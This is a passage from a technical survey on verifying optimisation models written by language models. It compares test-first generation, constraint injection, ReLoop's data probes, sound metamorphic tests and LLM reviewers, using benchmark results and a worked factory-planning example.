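Evidence from ordinary programming supports writing the tests first. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty Python programs written by five language models, leaving out those that failed more than half of a trusted set of tests. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code exposed 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote before any code. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't remove the effect. The tests written first still missed most of the faults, though the researchers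 had deliberately kept the ones that were hard to find.

Repeating until the model passes can also discard good tests. If the language model makes the same modelling mistake at every attempt, the system throws away each test that exposes the mistake along with the bad model. It then accepts a test suite only if the suite lacks such a test or contains the same mistake.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, a study of more than 100,000 tests written by eleven language models, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) point out the same difficulty for software in general. Mutation testing starts from tests that the original program passes, which excludes the tests that would expose its faults. They found mutation scores informative when the program could be assumed correct. For the ten wrong auxiliary models in the IBM study, a high score would only show that the tests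 detect changes to a wrong model.

Tests can also reject a correct optimisation model. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) had language models write checking programs from the description alone, for problems in constraint programming, a neighbouring field that also covers puzzles and timetables with no objective. The checking programs rejected between 14.7% and 26% of correct solutions, depending on the language model. When the same language models reviewed a correct optimisation model by reading it, they found fault with it between 28% and 73% of the time. Running a test is clearly better than asking for a review, but tests still reject about one correct solution in five, which is too many to accept every rejection without further checking.

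Their results confirm this. With Qwen3-Next, 77.7% of solutions were correct when models were repaired to satisfy the checking programs, compared with 78.0% without the programs. The score rose to 82.3% when further agents could read and overrule the checking programs. Tests derived from optimisation theory avoid the problem because no faithful model can fail them, as Li and Hai prove for their own tests. The next section explains this kind of test.

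A program that only checks the returned plan against the rules also fails to catch a plan that is allowed but not the best, such as the one the plant gets when the contract is reversed.

### Plans that break exactly one rule

Tests of single plans can check both that a model accepts valid plans and that it rejects invalid ones. *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) does this systematically for vehicle routing, where vans deliver to customers from a depot. Its method, called constraint injection, starts with a feasible plan and alters it to make several others, each of which breaks exactly one kind of rule. It then replaces the generated model's objective with a constant, fixes one plan at a time and runs the solver to check whether the model is feasible. The model should be feasible with the first plan and infeasible with each of the others.

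For the plant, four plans are enough to give every rule a test:

| Plan | Inspection hours (of 8) | Machining hours (of 10) | The model should |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 6) | 8 | 10 | Allow it |
| (1, 8) | 9 | 10 | Forbid it (inspection) |
| (3, 5) | 8 | 11 | Forbid it (machining) |
| (0, 8) | 8 | 8 | Forbid it (contract) |

A bad plan must break only one rule, or the test won't show which constraint ruled it out. Five housings and five brackets need ten inspection hours and fifteen machining hours, which exceeds both limits. A model without the inspection limit still rejects this plan because of the machining limit, so the test doesn't reveal the missing constraint.

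The bad plan should also exceed the limit only slightly, because a plan that is far over it will fail even if the limit is somewhat wrong. Luo and colleagues do this by adjusting the data. In one example, they move a customer to another van, which raises that van's load from 14.5 to 18.0, and set the vans' capacity to 17.48. The original plan stays within that capacity and the altered one just exceeds it.

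The test must also fix enough of the plan that the solver can't repair it. If the vans are identical and the test fixes only the order of the customers, the solver can move part of an overloaded route to another van. Luo and colleagues therefore require all the customers on a route to stay with one van.

The researchers used the method to filter training examples for VRPCoder, a language model with eight billion parameters that writes routing models. Of 7,347 generated programs with the right optimal value, 550 (7.5%) failed the injection test. Of these, 450 left out a rule, and 100 invented a rule or made one too strict. In the most common type of omission, found in 268 of the 450, the program accepted a plan that skipped a customer or contained a loop that never visited the depot. After training on the filtered examples, VRPCoder solved 93% of the test problems, compared with 89% when the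 researchers trained it without injection. They scored these problems by value matching, so the comparison may understate how much the model's constraints improved.

Experts first had to write a template for each type of routing problem and twelve ways of breaking a rule, and a trusted model confirmed which plans were good and which were bad. The generated program also had to name its routing variables in a set way so that the test could find them.

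Luo and colleagues acknowledge that plans with a single fault may miss errors that involve several constraints together. In the plant example, suppose the language model pools the two kinds of hours into one limit of eighteen, 3x + 2y ≤ 18, and keeps the contract. This model classifies all four plans in the table correctly. But it also allows four housings and three brackets, which need eleven machining hours, and its best plan is one housing and 7½ brackets, which need 8½ inspection hours.

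VeriSimpl uses a language model to label the plans, so it doesn't need a trusted model. For each constraint in the generated model, the solver produces up to three plans: one that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, one that just meets it and one that breaks it. All three satisfy the other constraints. The language model reads the description and judges whether each plan is allowed. Suppose the generated model allows seven inspection hours but the description allows eight. The solver might produce a plan that needs eight hours as an example of a forbidden plan, and a language model that reads the description correctly would allow it. VeriSimpl also hides one number in the best plan, such as the total profit, and asks the language model to work it out from the rest. The answer won't match if the generated model has counted a cost twice.

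Across four benchmarks, VeriSimpl with GPT-4o was right on 65.5% of problems, and on 91.5% of those where the generated model passed every check. But only 34.2% of its correct answers passed every check. With the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding figures were 72.8%, 78.5% and 23.0%. Passing every check is therefore useful evidence that an answer is correct, but failing one is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

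VeriSimpl's questions cover only constraints that the generated model contains. If the contract is missing, no question is about it, though a plan made to test another constraint might happen to include no housings. Abdul Rahman and colleagues report that most of the wrong models that passed came from a misreading that appeared in both the generated model and the language model's judgement, such as the meaning of "start time" in a shift-scheduling problem. Plans that a company has carried out, which a later section discusses, don't depend on anyone's reading of the description.

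## Checking how the answer moves when the data change

Even when nobody can work out the best plan by hand, a tester can often tell which way its value should move when the data change. If the plant gets an eleventh machining hour, its best profit can't fall, because every plan that was feasible with ten hours is still feasible with eleven. If the contract requires two housings instead of one, the best profit can't rise. A generated model that breaks either rule is wrong, and a tester can detect this without knowing that the right answer is $780.

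Each of these tests is a probe, in which the tester deliberately changes the data and solves the model again. The tester's prediction of how the answer will move depends on the role of the changed number in the description. The eight inspection hours are a capacity, the one contracted housing is a requirement, $120 is a profit, and the two machining hours per housing are a rate of use.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing and use it for programs whose correct output nobody knows. *Experience in engineering of scientific software* (2020) describes its use on a program that optimises oil pipelines, with predictions based on electricity tariffs and the pressure limits of each pipeline segment. Sensitivity analysis uses similar calculations, but there analysts trust the model and change its data to learn how much the answer depends on the data. A tester knows beforehand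 how the answer should move and treats any other movement as a sign of a fault.

### ReLoop's extreme changes

ReLoop, a system by Lian and colleagues, looks for constraints and objective terms that are entirely missing. This relies on the assumption that drastically changing a number the optimisation model uses will noticeably change the optimal value.

1. A language model reads the description and lists up to ten constraints and ten cost or revenue terms that the optimisation model should contain, with the data behind each.
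2. ReLoop changes these numbers one at a time and solves the model again. It multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and anything else by 0.01.
3. If the optimal value changes by less than 5%, ReLoop warns that the constraint or term is probably missing. It records a change of 5% to 30% as uncertain and takes no action. A larger change, or an infeasible model, counts as a pass.
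4. The language model receives the warnings and tries to repair the optimisation model, up to three times.

In the plant example, these probes reveal a missing contract that the answer on the original data does not. ReLoop raises the contract from one housing to a hundred, which makes a correct model infeasible. The model without the contract still returns $780, so ReLoop reports the contract as missing. It finds a missing inspection limit the same way, by cutting the limit from eight hours to 0.008.

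The probe misses some errors. If the language model writes seven inspection hours instead of eight, the probe passes because a thousandth of seven is still too little time for the contracted housing. "At least one housing" written as "exactly one" also passes, because a hundred housings are impossible under either rule. ReLoop also doesn't test rules that the language model left off its list. In the experiments, the same language model made the list and wrote the optimisation model, so it could overlook the same rule twice.

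ReLoop also flags some correct models. Suppose the description mentions a store with room for 100,000 items, and a correct model includes the limit x + y ≤ 100,000. ReLoop cuts the limit to 100, but the plant can't make more than eight items a day, so the optimal value stays at $780 and ReLoop reports the storage limit as missing. Small costs cause the same error. If each item needs 50 cents of packaging, the best plan earns $776, and making the packaging almost free raises this to nearly $780. Because this change is only 0.5%, ReLoop reports that the objective lacks the packaging cost.

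A false alarm matters because the language model then tries to repair a correct model. To guard against this, ReLoop rejects repairs that rewrite the data, because Lian and colleagues had seen language models invent numbers at this stage. It also undoes a repair, and stops, if the program crashes or the optimal value moves by more than 4%. But the 4% rule can undo correct repairs too. In the plant, adding the missing inspection limit lowers the optimal value from $840 to $780, a change of 7%, so ReLoop would go back to the faulty model.

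### What ReLoop gained

Lian and colleagues added ReLoop's three parts one at a time to measure the effect of each. The first is a prompt that makes the language model analyse the problem, write formulas, write code and check the code against the description. The second is a repair loop for crashes and for infeasible or unbounded models, and the third is the probes. The table shows the results on 203 problems from MAMO-ComplexLP, a benchmark of LPs and MILPs with fairly short descriptions.

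| Parts in use | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request only | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| With the four-step prompt | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| With repair of crashes and infeasible models | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| With the probes | 79.8% | 62.6% |

The probes were the most useful part for Claude. The repairs that followed them corrected eleven answers and made two correct ones wrong. For DeepSeek, the repairs corrected four answers and made none wrong.

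On the 100 problems of IndustryOR, the complete system raised Claude's score from 66% to 68% and DeepSeek's from 50% to 62%, but most of DeepSeek's gain came from repairing programs that had failed to run. On RetailOpt-190, a set of retail inventory problems, the probes did not raise the share of exactly right answers. Lian and colleagues explain that the language models had broken down the whole problem in the wrong way, and that an optimisation model built that way still responds plausibly to each probe. In one case, the four-step prompt lowered a score. OptMATH, a language model trained to write optimisation models, fell from 56.2% to 31.0% on MAMO-ComplexLP, largely because the prompt didn't fit the format it had learned.

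Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compared repairs by ReLoop, Opt-Verifier and their own method. They used an SMT solver to check the formulas that a language model had written against the model that its code built, and in 1,905 cases the solver proved that the two disagreed. After repair by ReLoop, 44.8% of these cases had a right answer and formulas that matched the code, compared with 49.4% for Opt-Verifier, in which language models review the structure and the solution, and 50.9% for Zhang and colleagues' method. The measure favours their method, which is designed to make formulas and code agree, while ReLoop tests only the code.

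### Tests that no faithful model can fail

Li and Hai replace ReLoop's threshold with predictions that optimisation theory guarantees. Their tests are sound: no faithful model can fail one, so a failure proves an error. They check that the model maximises or minimises as described, and they also use six kinds of probe.

| Test | Change to the data | What a faithful model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Raise or lower one number | Improve, worsen or stay the same, according to the number's role |
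| Curvature | Set a limit to three evenly spaced values | Gain no more from the second increase than from the first |
| Resource cut to zero | Set a capacity to zero, or a requirement to a huge value | Become infeasible, if the trusted constraints do |
| Activity priced out | Make a product's cost, or its use of a resource, enormous | Return the same value as if the plant could not make the product |
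| Requirements set to zero | Remove all demand from a problem that minimises cost | Return a cost of exactly zero |
| Exchange | Swap all the numbers of two products that the description treats alike | Return the same value as before |

The **direction** test relies on the argument at the start of this section, which also holds for whole-number variables. It catches a reversed inspection limit, x + y ≥ 8. Doubling the inspection hours turns this into x + y ≥ 16, which no plan can satisfy with ten machining hours. More capacity can't make a problem infeasible, so the model must be wrong. Increasing the inspection hours only to nine would miss the error, because the reversed model still returns $840.

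The **curvature** test checks for diminishing returns. With b inspection hours, where b is at least 1, the plant's best profit is the smallest of 120b, 60b + 300 and 840. Each of these is an upper limit on profit derived from a set of multipliers, as in the proof that no plan earns more than $780. The smallest of several straight lines never gets steeper as b grows, so an extra hour is never worth more than the one before. Each hour adds $120 through the fifth, $60 from the sixth through the ninth, and nothing after that. The test allows fractional units because requiring whole units can break the pattern. If the plant made only whole housings, a third machining hour would add nothing and a fourth would add $120.

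To **price out** brackets, the tester raises a bracket's machining time from one hour to a million. The best plan is then five housings and no brackets, worth $600, the same as if the plant couldn't make brackets at all. If the language model left brackets out of the machining limit, the change has no effect, and its optimisation model fails the test by still returning five housings and three brackets, worth $870. The tester can't price out housings, because the contract requires one.

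One check for problems that minimise cost is to set all requirements to zero. A company that pays only for what it delivers should spend nothing when nobody orders anything. If the model still gives a cost, it may contain a fixed charge that isn't in the description, or it may be maximising cost by mistake. The test doesn't apply if the description includes a fixed cost, such as rent.

The **exchange** test is the only one that changes the numbers of two products together. It applies to the plant without its contract, because the description then treats housings and brackets alike. The test swaps all their numbers, so that a housing earns $90 and takes one machining hour while a bracket earns $120 and takes two. Only the names have changed, so the optimal value must still be $780. Suppose the generated model counts a housing's machining time twice, as 4x + y ≤ 10. It returns $740 before the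 swap and $600 afterwards, when its constraint becomes 2x + 2y ≤ 10, so it fails. Changing one number at a time does not reveal this error, because the model behaves exactly like a correct model of a plant whose housings take four hours.

Li and Hai add tests based on properties that hold for every MILP, whether or not it is formulated correctly. For example, doubling the whole objective must double the optimal value, and removing a constraint or allowing fractional values can't make the best plan worse. These tests find faults in how the program reads the solver's results, such as taking the optimal value from the wrong place or giving shadow prices the wrong sign, but they can't find a wrong formulation.

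### A missing limit and a missing profit

Suppose again that a housing earns $140 and a bracket $60. The best plan is five housings, worth $700, with or without the inspection limit. If the inspection hours fall to zero, the faithful model becomes infeasible, because the contract requires a housing and there is no time to inspect it. The model without the limit still returns $700, which proves it is wrong.

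Now suppose the language model writes all the constraints correctly but leaves the bracket's profit out of the objective, so the optimisation model maximises 140x. This faulty model also returns five housings and $700. ReLoop then multiplies the bracket's profit by 100, to $6,000. A correct model would switch to one housing and seven brackets, for a profit of $42,140. The faulty model still returns $700, so ReLoop detects the error.

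The faulty model passes every test in the table. It passes the direction test because raising a profit doesn't lower its optimal value. The test can't require an increase, because a correct model may not give one. If a bracket earns $65, the best plan is still five housings, since a bracket has to earn more than $70 to be worth making. The tester also can't rule out brackets by setting their profit to zero. Li and Hai show that this isn't the same as banning the product, because a company may still make something that earns nothing if another product depends on it. The exchange test doesn't apply because the contract covers only housings.

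A sound test for this error is still possible. Making one housing and one bracket is clearly feasible. If a bracket earned $1,000, that plan would earn $1,140, so a faithful model must return at least that much. The faulty model returns $700. This test resembles ReLoop's probe, but it compares the result with the earnings of a plan that the tester knows to be feasible instead of with a percentage.

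### How many errors the tests caught

Li and Hai built 326 correct models from the official annotations of the NL4Opt word problems, and their tests flagged none of them. Their reimplementation of ReLoop's test, with the same extreme changes and 5% threshold, flagged 54.9%. In theory their own tests never flag a correct model, so the first result mainly confirms that the program works and that the solver's rounding doesn't cause false flags. The 54.9% is more informative, but the reimplementation left out ReLoop's safeguards, so the figure measures how often the test warns needlessly, not how often ReLoop spoils a correct model.

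To measure how well errors were detected, they made 6,947 mutants, each with one error. They ran their own tests once with the complete official constraints and once with only the role of each number.

| Error in the mutant | Mutants | Sound tests, constraints available | Sound tests, roles only | ReLoop's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise and minimise swapped | 326 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
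| Constraint reversed | 849 | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Limit fixed in the formula, not taken from the data | 709 | 60.8% | 37.5% | 91.3% |
| Cost or profit left out | 647 | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Constraint left out | 846 | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 693 | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Rate of use or price fixed in the formula | 755 | 38.8% | 38.8% | 94.8% |
| Rates of two products swapped in a constraint | 720 | 27.1% | 26.8% | 78.5% |
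| One number ten times too large | 750 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| Whole objective doubled | 326 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Redundant constraint added | 326 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

ReLoop's test flagged more mutants in most rows, but its flags are weaker evidence of a fault because it also flagged 54.9% of correct models. It flagged 56.4% of the models that maximised when they should minimise, or the reverse, which is hardly more. It flagged models with missing constraints much more often, but if one model in ten lacked a constraint and the rest were correct, only about 15% of the models it flagged would be faulty.

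Outside the last three rows, 1,321 of 5,545 mutants (23.8%) still had the right optimal value, so value matching would accept them. The sound tests caught 40.4% of these mutants when the constraints were available.

### Why missing constraints become invisible

Detection of missing constraints falls from 42.9% to zero when the tests use only the roles. The test that cuts a resource to zero requires knowing in advance that the faithful model will become infeasible. Li and Hai determined this by solving the complete official constraints with the capacity set to zero. They predicted infeasibility this way for 270 of the 846 mutants with a missing constraint, and the tests caught all 270.

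Without a list of constraints from the description, the tests can rely only on the generated model. If a plant model omits the inspection limit, nothing in it suggests that setting inspection hours to zero should change the profit. The profit stays the same, and the direction test accepts this because a slack limit would give the same result. The questions that Abdul Rahman and colleagues ask a language model have the same gap. ReLoop can find missing constraints because it takes its list from the description and assumes that every item on it matters.

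A company with a complete, trusted set of constraints would already have most of a reference model and could compare the generated model with it directly. The figures for roles alone are therefore more realistic for a new problem. But a tester can predict infeasibility without knowing every constraint. In the plant, the inspection limit and the contract together rule out every plan when there are no inspection hours, and adding constraints can't make a plan possible again. A tester who finds two such rules in the description can cut the resource to zero and expect "infeasible" without formulating the rest. The prediction is as reliable as the tester's reading of the two rules.

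### False alarms in use

The tests are guaranteed to raise no false alarms only if every number has the right role. For a new problem, a language model first reads the description and lists the numbers and their roles in a table. It then writes the optimisation model, which may refer to the numbers only through this table, so that the tester can find where each one is used. If the language model lists the two machining hours that a housing needs as a capacity, the direction test checks that profit rises when this number rises. In a correct model profit falls, so the test raises a false alarm.

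Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, wrote 562 models of NL4Opt problems that had the right optimal value, and the sound tests flagged 155 of them. Li and Hai compared all 155 with the problem texts. A language model made the first pass, and people then checked every apparent error, every uncertain case and a sample of the others. In five cases the tests had found a real error. In another 31, the alarm came from a wrong role in the table, but the model contained a different error. The remaining 119 models were faithful, so the tests falsely flagged about 21% of the models with the right value.

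They reduced this by skipping a test when a number's role in the table doesn't match its place in the model. Flags on the 562 models fell from 155 to 13. But the tests also flagged a smaller share of the models that had a wrong value, 15.9% instead of 27.6%, because a capacity in the wrong place is sometimes a real error.

Whether ReLoop's noisier test is better than the sound tests depends on the cost of missing an error. On the 5,769 models that Qwen wrote for four benchmarks, ReLoop's test raised 3,508 flags and the sound tests raised 1,094. Li and Hai calculate that ReLoop's test is cheaper when a missed error costs at least 1.75 times as much as reviewing a flag. A bad production plan usually costs far more than that, so the noisier test would often be worth using. The calculation leaves out an advantage of the sound tests, whose flags identify the number and the rule that the model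 breaks. It also depends on Qwen being a weak modeller, since about two-thirds of its models had the wrong value. A better language model would write mostly correct models, and many more of ReLoop's flags would be false.

Automatically discarding flagged models can be worse than ignoring the flags. For each of 644 easy problems from the MAMO benchmark, Qwen wrote up to eight usable models, and the most common optimal value among them was right for 43.6% of the problems. When the researchers first discarded the models that ReLoop's test had flagged, the figure fell to 29.8%. When they instead discarded the models that failed the sound tests, it was almost unchanged, at 42.4%.

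### Why no threshold is safe

A lower threshold would not fix ReLoop's false alarms. Li and Hai prove that no threshold gives a test that is both sound and useful, and the storage example shows why. For any threshold above zero, some correct model has a capacity so large that a thousandth of it is still more than enough. Its optimal value doesn't change, and a change of zero is below the threshold, so the test flags a correct model. If the threshold is zero, the test never flags anything, because no change is smaller than zero. Lian and colleagues found in their experiments that moving the threshold anywhere between 1% and 10% changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

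A deeper cut doesn't solve the problem either. Cutting the plant's storage to zero instead of 100 would make the correct model infeasible, so it would pass the test. But Li and Hai also describe a bakery chain that supplies four stores from up to three depots. The cheapest plan opens the Brook and Carle depots and leaves Aston closed, at a cost of $2,760 a week. Cutting Aston's capacity, even to zero, doesn't change this plan or its cost, because no crates leave Aston. ReLoop's test raised four warnings about a correct model of this problem, and the first concerned Aston.

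That model passed the sound tests. The tests also caught a deliberate error that swapped Brook's capacity of 190 crates with one store's demand for 110. In the faulty model, more capacity made the problem infeasible and more demand made the plan cheaper. But the tests missed a more expensive error, in which the researchers deleted the rule that Brook can ship crates only if it is open. The model then left out the $610 cost of running Brook and gave a total of $2,150. The tests had no trusted constraints against which to check for the missing limit.

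The sound tests also rely on an approximation, because a program can't make a product infinitely expensive. Instead, it solves the model with two very large costs, such as a million and a billion, and checks that the optimal value has stopped changing. In a constructed problem where one activity cost ten billion times as much as another, this check rejected a correct model until the researchers used larger costs. Few real problems contain such extreme ratios.

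### Errors that the probes cannot show

Some of the zeros in the table of mutants are harmless. For example, doubling the whole objective affects no decision, and no test that compares the model's own optimal values can detect it.

Unit errors are more serious. The sound tests caught 38.8% of the mutants in which one number was ten times too large, nearly all of them through the exchange test. The other tests rarely catch these errors because a model with a wrong factor is still a correct model of a different plant. The exchange test needs two products that the description treats alike, and the plant's contract is enough to rule that test out. A generated model that counts a housing's machining time in minutes would therefore pass the direction, curvature and pricing-out tests. Comparing the model's coefficients with the description is a better check for this kind of error.

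The probes also fail to reveal a constraint if it never affects the answer in any of them. The redundant constraint y ≤ 8 from an earlier section is an example. With more inspection hours, the machining limit and the contract still keep the plant to eight brackets. With more machining hours, the inspection limit and the contract keep it to seven. Changing the contract, a profit or any product's inspection or machining time doesn't make a ninth bracket possible either. Only a probe that changes two numbers at once, such as raising both capacities to twelve hours, shows that the constraint doesn't belong in the model.

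## Review by language models and agreement between several models

When a company has neither a trusted model nor reliable tests, the easiest evidence to get is another opinion, either from a review or from agreement between several models. In a review, a language model reads the finished optimisation model alongside the description and judges whether the two match. OptArgus does this with specialist reviewers. To check for agreement, the user compares several optimisation models of the same problem that were written separately. If most of them return the same answer, the user takes that answer to be right.

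Review by a language model and agreement between several models, like tests written by a language model, are useful only if the reviewer or the other authors make mistakes that are at least partly independent of those in the model being checked. A reviewer that misreads the description in the same way as the author will approve the model, and ten more models with the same misreading give no further evidence that the first is correct. Nobody can check this independence for a single new problem, but several experiments show how far it holds on average.

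### Translating the model back into words

Comparing prose with formulas is hard. *Opt-Verifier* describes a system that turns the formulas and the solver's plan back into words, so that the reviewer compares text with text. The system uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, for every role.

1. One agent reads the description and records the standard type of problem it resembles, the variant of that type, and the individual rules, including rules that such problems usually have but this description may not state.
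2. A second agent writes the optimisation model from the description and this record.
3. A third translates the formulas back into a record of the same form, and a fourth compares the two records and comments on any difference.
4. After the solver has run, one agent explains the plan in the terms of the problem and another judges whether it makes sense.
5. A last agent revises the optimisation model in the light of the comments.

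The main example is a network of canals between nine reservoirs. Each canal has a capacity, and the task is to send as much water as possible from reservoir 0 to reservoir 8. The language model limited the flow in each canal and maximised the water leaving reservoir 0, but it omitted the flow-balance constraint, which requires each reservoir in between to release exactly as much as it receives. The description didn't state this rule. Without it, the solver fills every canal to capacity. If one canal can carry ten units a day from reservoir 0 to a middle reservoir, and another can carry four units a day from there to reservoir 8, the faulty model's answer is ten, although only four can arrive.

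Both reviews expose the error. GPT-4o-mini had recognised the task as a maximum-flow problem, and when the researchers asked it for the standard formulation, it wrote the missing rule, flow balance. So the record from the first step contains a rule that is missing from the back-translation. The reviewer of the plan can also see that more water enters the middle reservoir than leaves it. The same language model that left the rule out supplied it when asked a different question, so its second reading was partly independent of its first.

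A standard problem supplies only the rules typical of its type. The plant resembles the textbook product-mix problem, which has capacity limits but no contract, so the contract has to come from the description. The comparison can also add rules that don't belong, as in the inventory problem of an earlier section, where a language model ruled out late deliveries that the company allowed. Reviewing the plan would not reveal a contract missing from the optimisation model, because the plan (2, 6) satisfies the contract anyway.

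Across five benchmarks, the system solved 64.3% of the problems, compared with 32.7% for GPT-4o-mini alone and 58.1% for OpenAI's o1, a much stronger reasoning model. The reviews account for only part of the gain, because the record of the problem's structure also improves the first draft. On MAMO-ComplexLP, the complete system scored 66.7%, against 55.2% without the review of the structure and 53.1% without the review of the plan. Some of the scores depend on faulty answer keys. The system scored 96.5% on NL4Opt but 86.0% on a cleaned version of it.

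The researchers also tested the reviewers directly. They wrote correct models for thirty IndustryOR problems and made nine faulty copies of each by deleting or rewriting variables and constraints. Precision, the share of rejected models that really were faulty, ranged from 83% to 93%. Because nine-tenths of the models were faulty, a reviewer that rejected every model would have scored 90%, and both reviews scored below that on the hardest problems.

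A second test used errors that language models had actually made and measured the share that each review caught. The paper doesn't state how many errors the test included.

| Error in | Review of the structure | Review of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | 83% | 95% |
| Constraints | 67% | 79% |
| Objective | 89% | 94% |
| Numbers | not given | 72% |

Both reviews caught constraint errors less often than errors in variables or objectives. This is a drawback because constraint errors were the most common kind in several of the counts in an earlier section.

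When a problem is too large to solve quickly, the system tests the same formulas on a small set of invented data. In one warehouse problem, a trial with ten warehouses and twenty customers showed two closed warehouses serving customers, so the constraint that only open warehouses may ship was missing or wrong. A small trial can expose such errors because an abstract model has the same formulas at any size. It can't show that the code reads the real data from the wrong column.

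### Reviewing each step from text to code

A review at the end shows that there is an error but not always where it began. *TriVAL* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a reviewer after each of three steps.

The first step produces a written specification that lists the facts in the description, the ambiguous points and the reading the system chose for each. The reviewer checks that the facts are complete, that nothing is invented and that the chosen readings fit the text. For "Housings are sold with two brackets each", the system should list both readings and choose one. It bases its choice on the context and modelling conventions without asking the user, but it writes the choice down, so a plant manager could read it and object.

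In the second step, four agents each write a complete formulation. One focuses on the data and their indices, one on the variables, one on the constraints and one on the objective. Another agent selects the best of the four, and the reviewer examines it. The system patches a local fault, such as a missing term, but asks the four agents for new formulations if the choice of variables is unsuitable.

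The third step writes the code and repairs any crashes. The reviewer then compares the code with the formulas and looks at the solver's result. If the code matches the formulas but the result is still abnormal, the system revises the formulas instead of the code. Each reviewer has up to five rounds. The system then continues regardless, so a finished answer may not have passed every review.

One of their cases shows why it matters which stage is reviewed. A formulation applied a warehouse's capacity to the stock left at the end of the month instead of the stock just after a purchase. The code reproduced this mistake exactly, and the solver reported that the model was infeasible. That message doesn't show that a constraint's timing is wrong, but the reviewer of the formulas found the error.

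Fang and colleagues tested the system on IndustryOR and on NL4COP, their own collection of 150 long problems in areas such as routing, packing and scheduling. They ran each version five times. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in every role, the best run on NL4COP solved 87.3% of the problems with the reviews and 69.3% without them. On IndustryOR the figures were 89.9% and 78.8%. The review of the formulas mattered most. Without it, the best run on NL4COP solved 76.0%.

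| Cause of failure on NL4COP | Without reviews | With reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 30 | 12 |
| Variables | 12 | 6 |
| Code | 4 | 2 |
| All failures (of 150) | 46 | 20 |

This is good evidence for the premise, because the same language model wrote and reviewed the optimisation models. It must have detected many of its own mistakes in review. The twelve remaining constraint errors are ones it approved or couldn't repair.

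The reviewers also seem to have rejected many correct formulations. On NL4COP, only 46% of formulations passed their first review, yet without any reviews at least 66% of the final answers were right. So the reviewer probably sent back a formulation that would have given the right answer on roughly a fifth of the problems or more. Accuracy still rose overall, but the complete system used about 50% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on NL4COP than the version without reviews, and 88% more on IndustryOR.

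Fang and colleagues also added their second and third reviewers to a different system, OR-LLM-Agent, which already formulates the model, writes the code and repairs crashes. Its accuracy on NL4COP rose from 52.0% to an average of 70.2%.

### Small cases that a language model can judge

VeriSimpl, described earlier, asks its reviewer narrower questions about single plans and hidden numbers. For example, "May the plant make one housing and eight brackets in a day?" is easier to answer than "Is this model correct?" VeriSimpl also asks the language model to find the complete best plan without a solver.

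Abdul Rahman and colleagues use these checks to choose between optimisation models. The language model writes up to ten candidates, and VeriSimpl picks the one that passes the largest share of checks. A judgement about which variables must be whole numbers breaks ties. Averaged over four benchmarks, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 56.6% to 65.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 62.5% to 72.8%. The comparison doesn't include a plain majority vote among the same candidates, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the checks rather than from having several candidates to choose from.

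More checks didn't always make a pass more trustworthy. The table compares a version that judged only single plans with one that ran all the checks.

| Language model and checks | Right, among models that passed every check | Passed every check, among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single plans only | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o, all checks | 91.5% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, single plans only | 77.8% | 76.0% |
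| DeepSeek-R1, all checks | 78.5% | 22.8% |

For GPT-4o the stricter standard bought a real gain in reliability. For DeepSeek-R1 it mainly discarded correct answers.

One wrong model that passed was for a company that makes two dog foods. The model subtracted the cost of mixing and packaging from revenue but left out the cost of the grain and meat. When VeriSimpl hid the total profit, the language model worked it out from the description, subtracted every cost and got a different figure, so the check rightly failed. In another run the language model also left out the ingredient costs and the check passed, so the result depended on chance. The checks that hid a production quantity passed regardless, because a reviewer given part of the answer can reproduce the author's mistake from it, and here the language model worked out the missing quantity from the faulty profit that VeriSimpl had supplied.

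Abdul Rahman and colleagues' other case is less clear than they suggest. A bus service needs 60, 70, 60, 50, 20 and 30 drivers in six successive four-hour periods, and each driver works two periods in a row. They believe that the accepted model treated its variables as drivers present in a period instead of drivers starting in it, and they count its answer of 150 drivers as a false pass, but 150 is the correct minimum. Every driver covers exactly one of the second, fourth and sixth periods, which need 150 drivers between them, and starting 60, 10, 50, 0, 20 and 10 drivers in the six periods meets every requirement. A model that staffed each period separately would have given 290, so the total of 150 doesn't show that the accepted model was wrong.

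### How reliable the judges are

Li and Hai compared reviewers on the same set of NL4Opt models: 132 mutants (twelve for each of eleven kinds of error) and 60 correct models. Each language model read the problem and the optimisation model and answered "correct" or "incorrect". The last two rows give the results of ReLoop's test and the sound tests from the previous section.

| Reviewer | Mutants caught | Correct models condemned |
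|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, one verdict | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five verdicts | 93.2% | 11.7% |
| ReLoop's test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Sound tests | 47.7% | 0.0% |

The two small language models are the same size but failed in opposite ways. Qwen rejected more than half of the correct models, while the other, which its developers had trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, missed most of the mutants. DeepSeek-V4-flash was far better than either. Taking the majority of five verdicts cut the number of correct models it rejected from twelve to seven, because some of its errors were random, as in the dog-food case. Allowing it longer reasoning didn't help, as that version rejected 30.0% of the correct models and caught no more mutants than the vote.

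Voting doesn't remove errors that a language model makes every time. In most of the false alarms, the judges rejected a model because its variables could take fractional values, although the official annotations allow them. The judges were as confident in these verdicts as in their correct ones. Li and Hai count all these rejections as mistakes, but some may be reasonable, because the problem description often doesn't make clear whether fractions are allowed, as with the plant's 1.5 housings a day.

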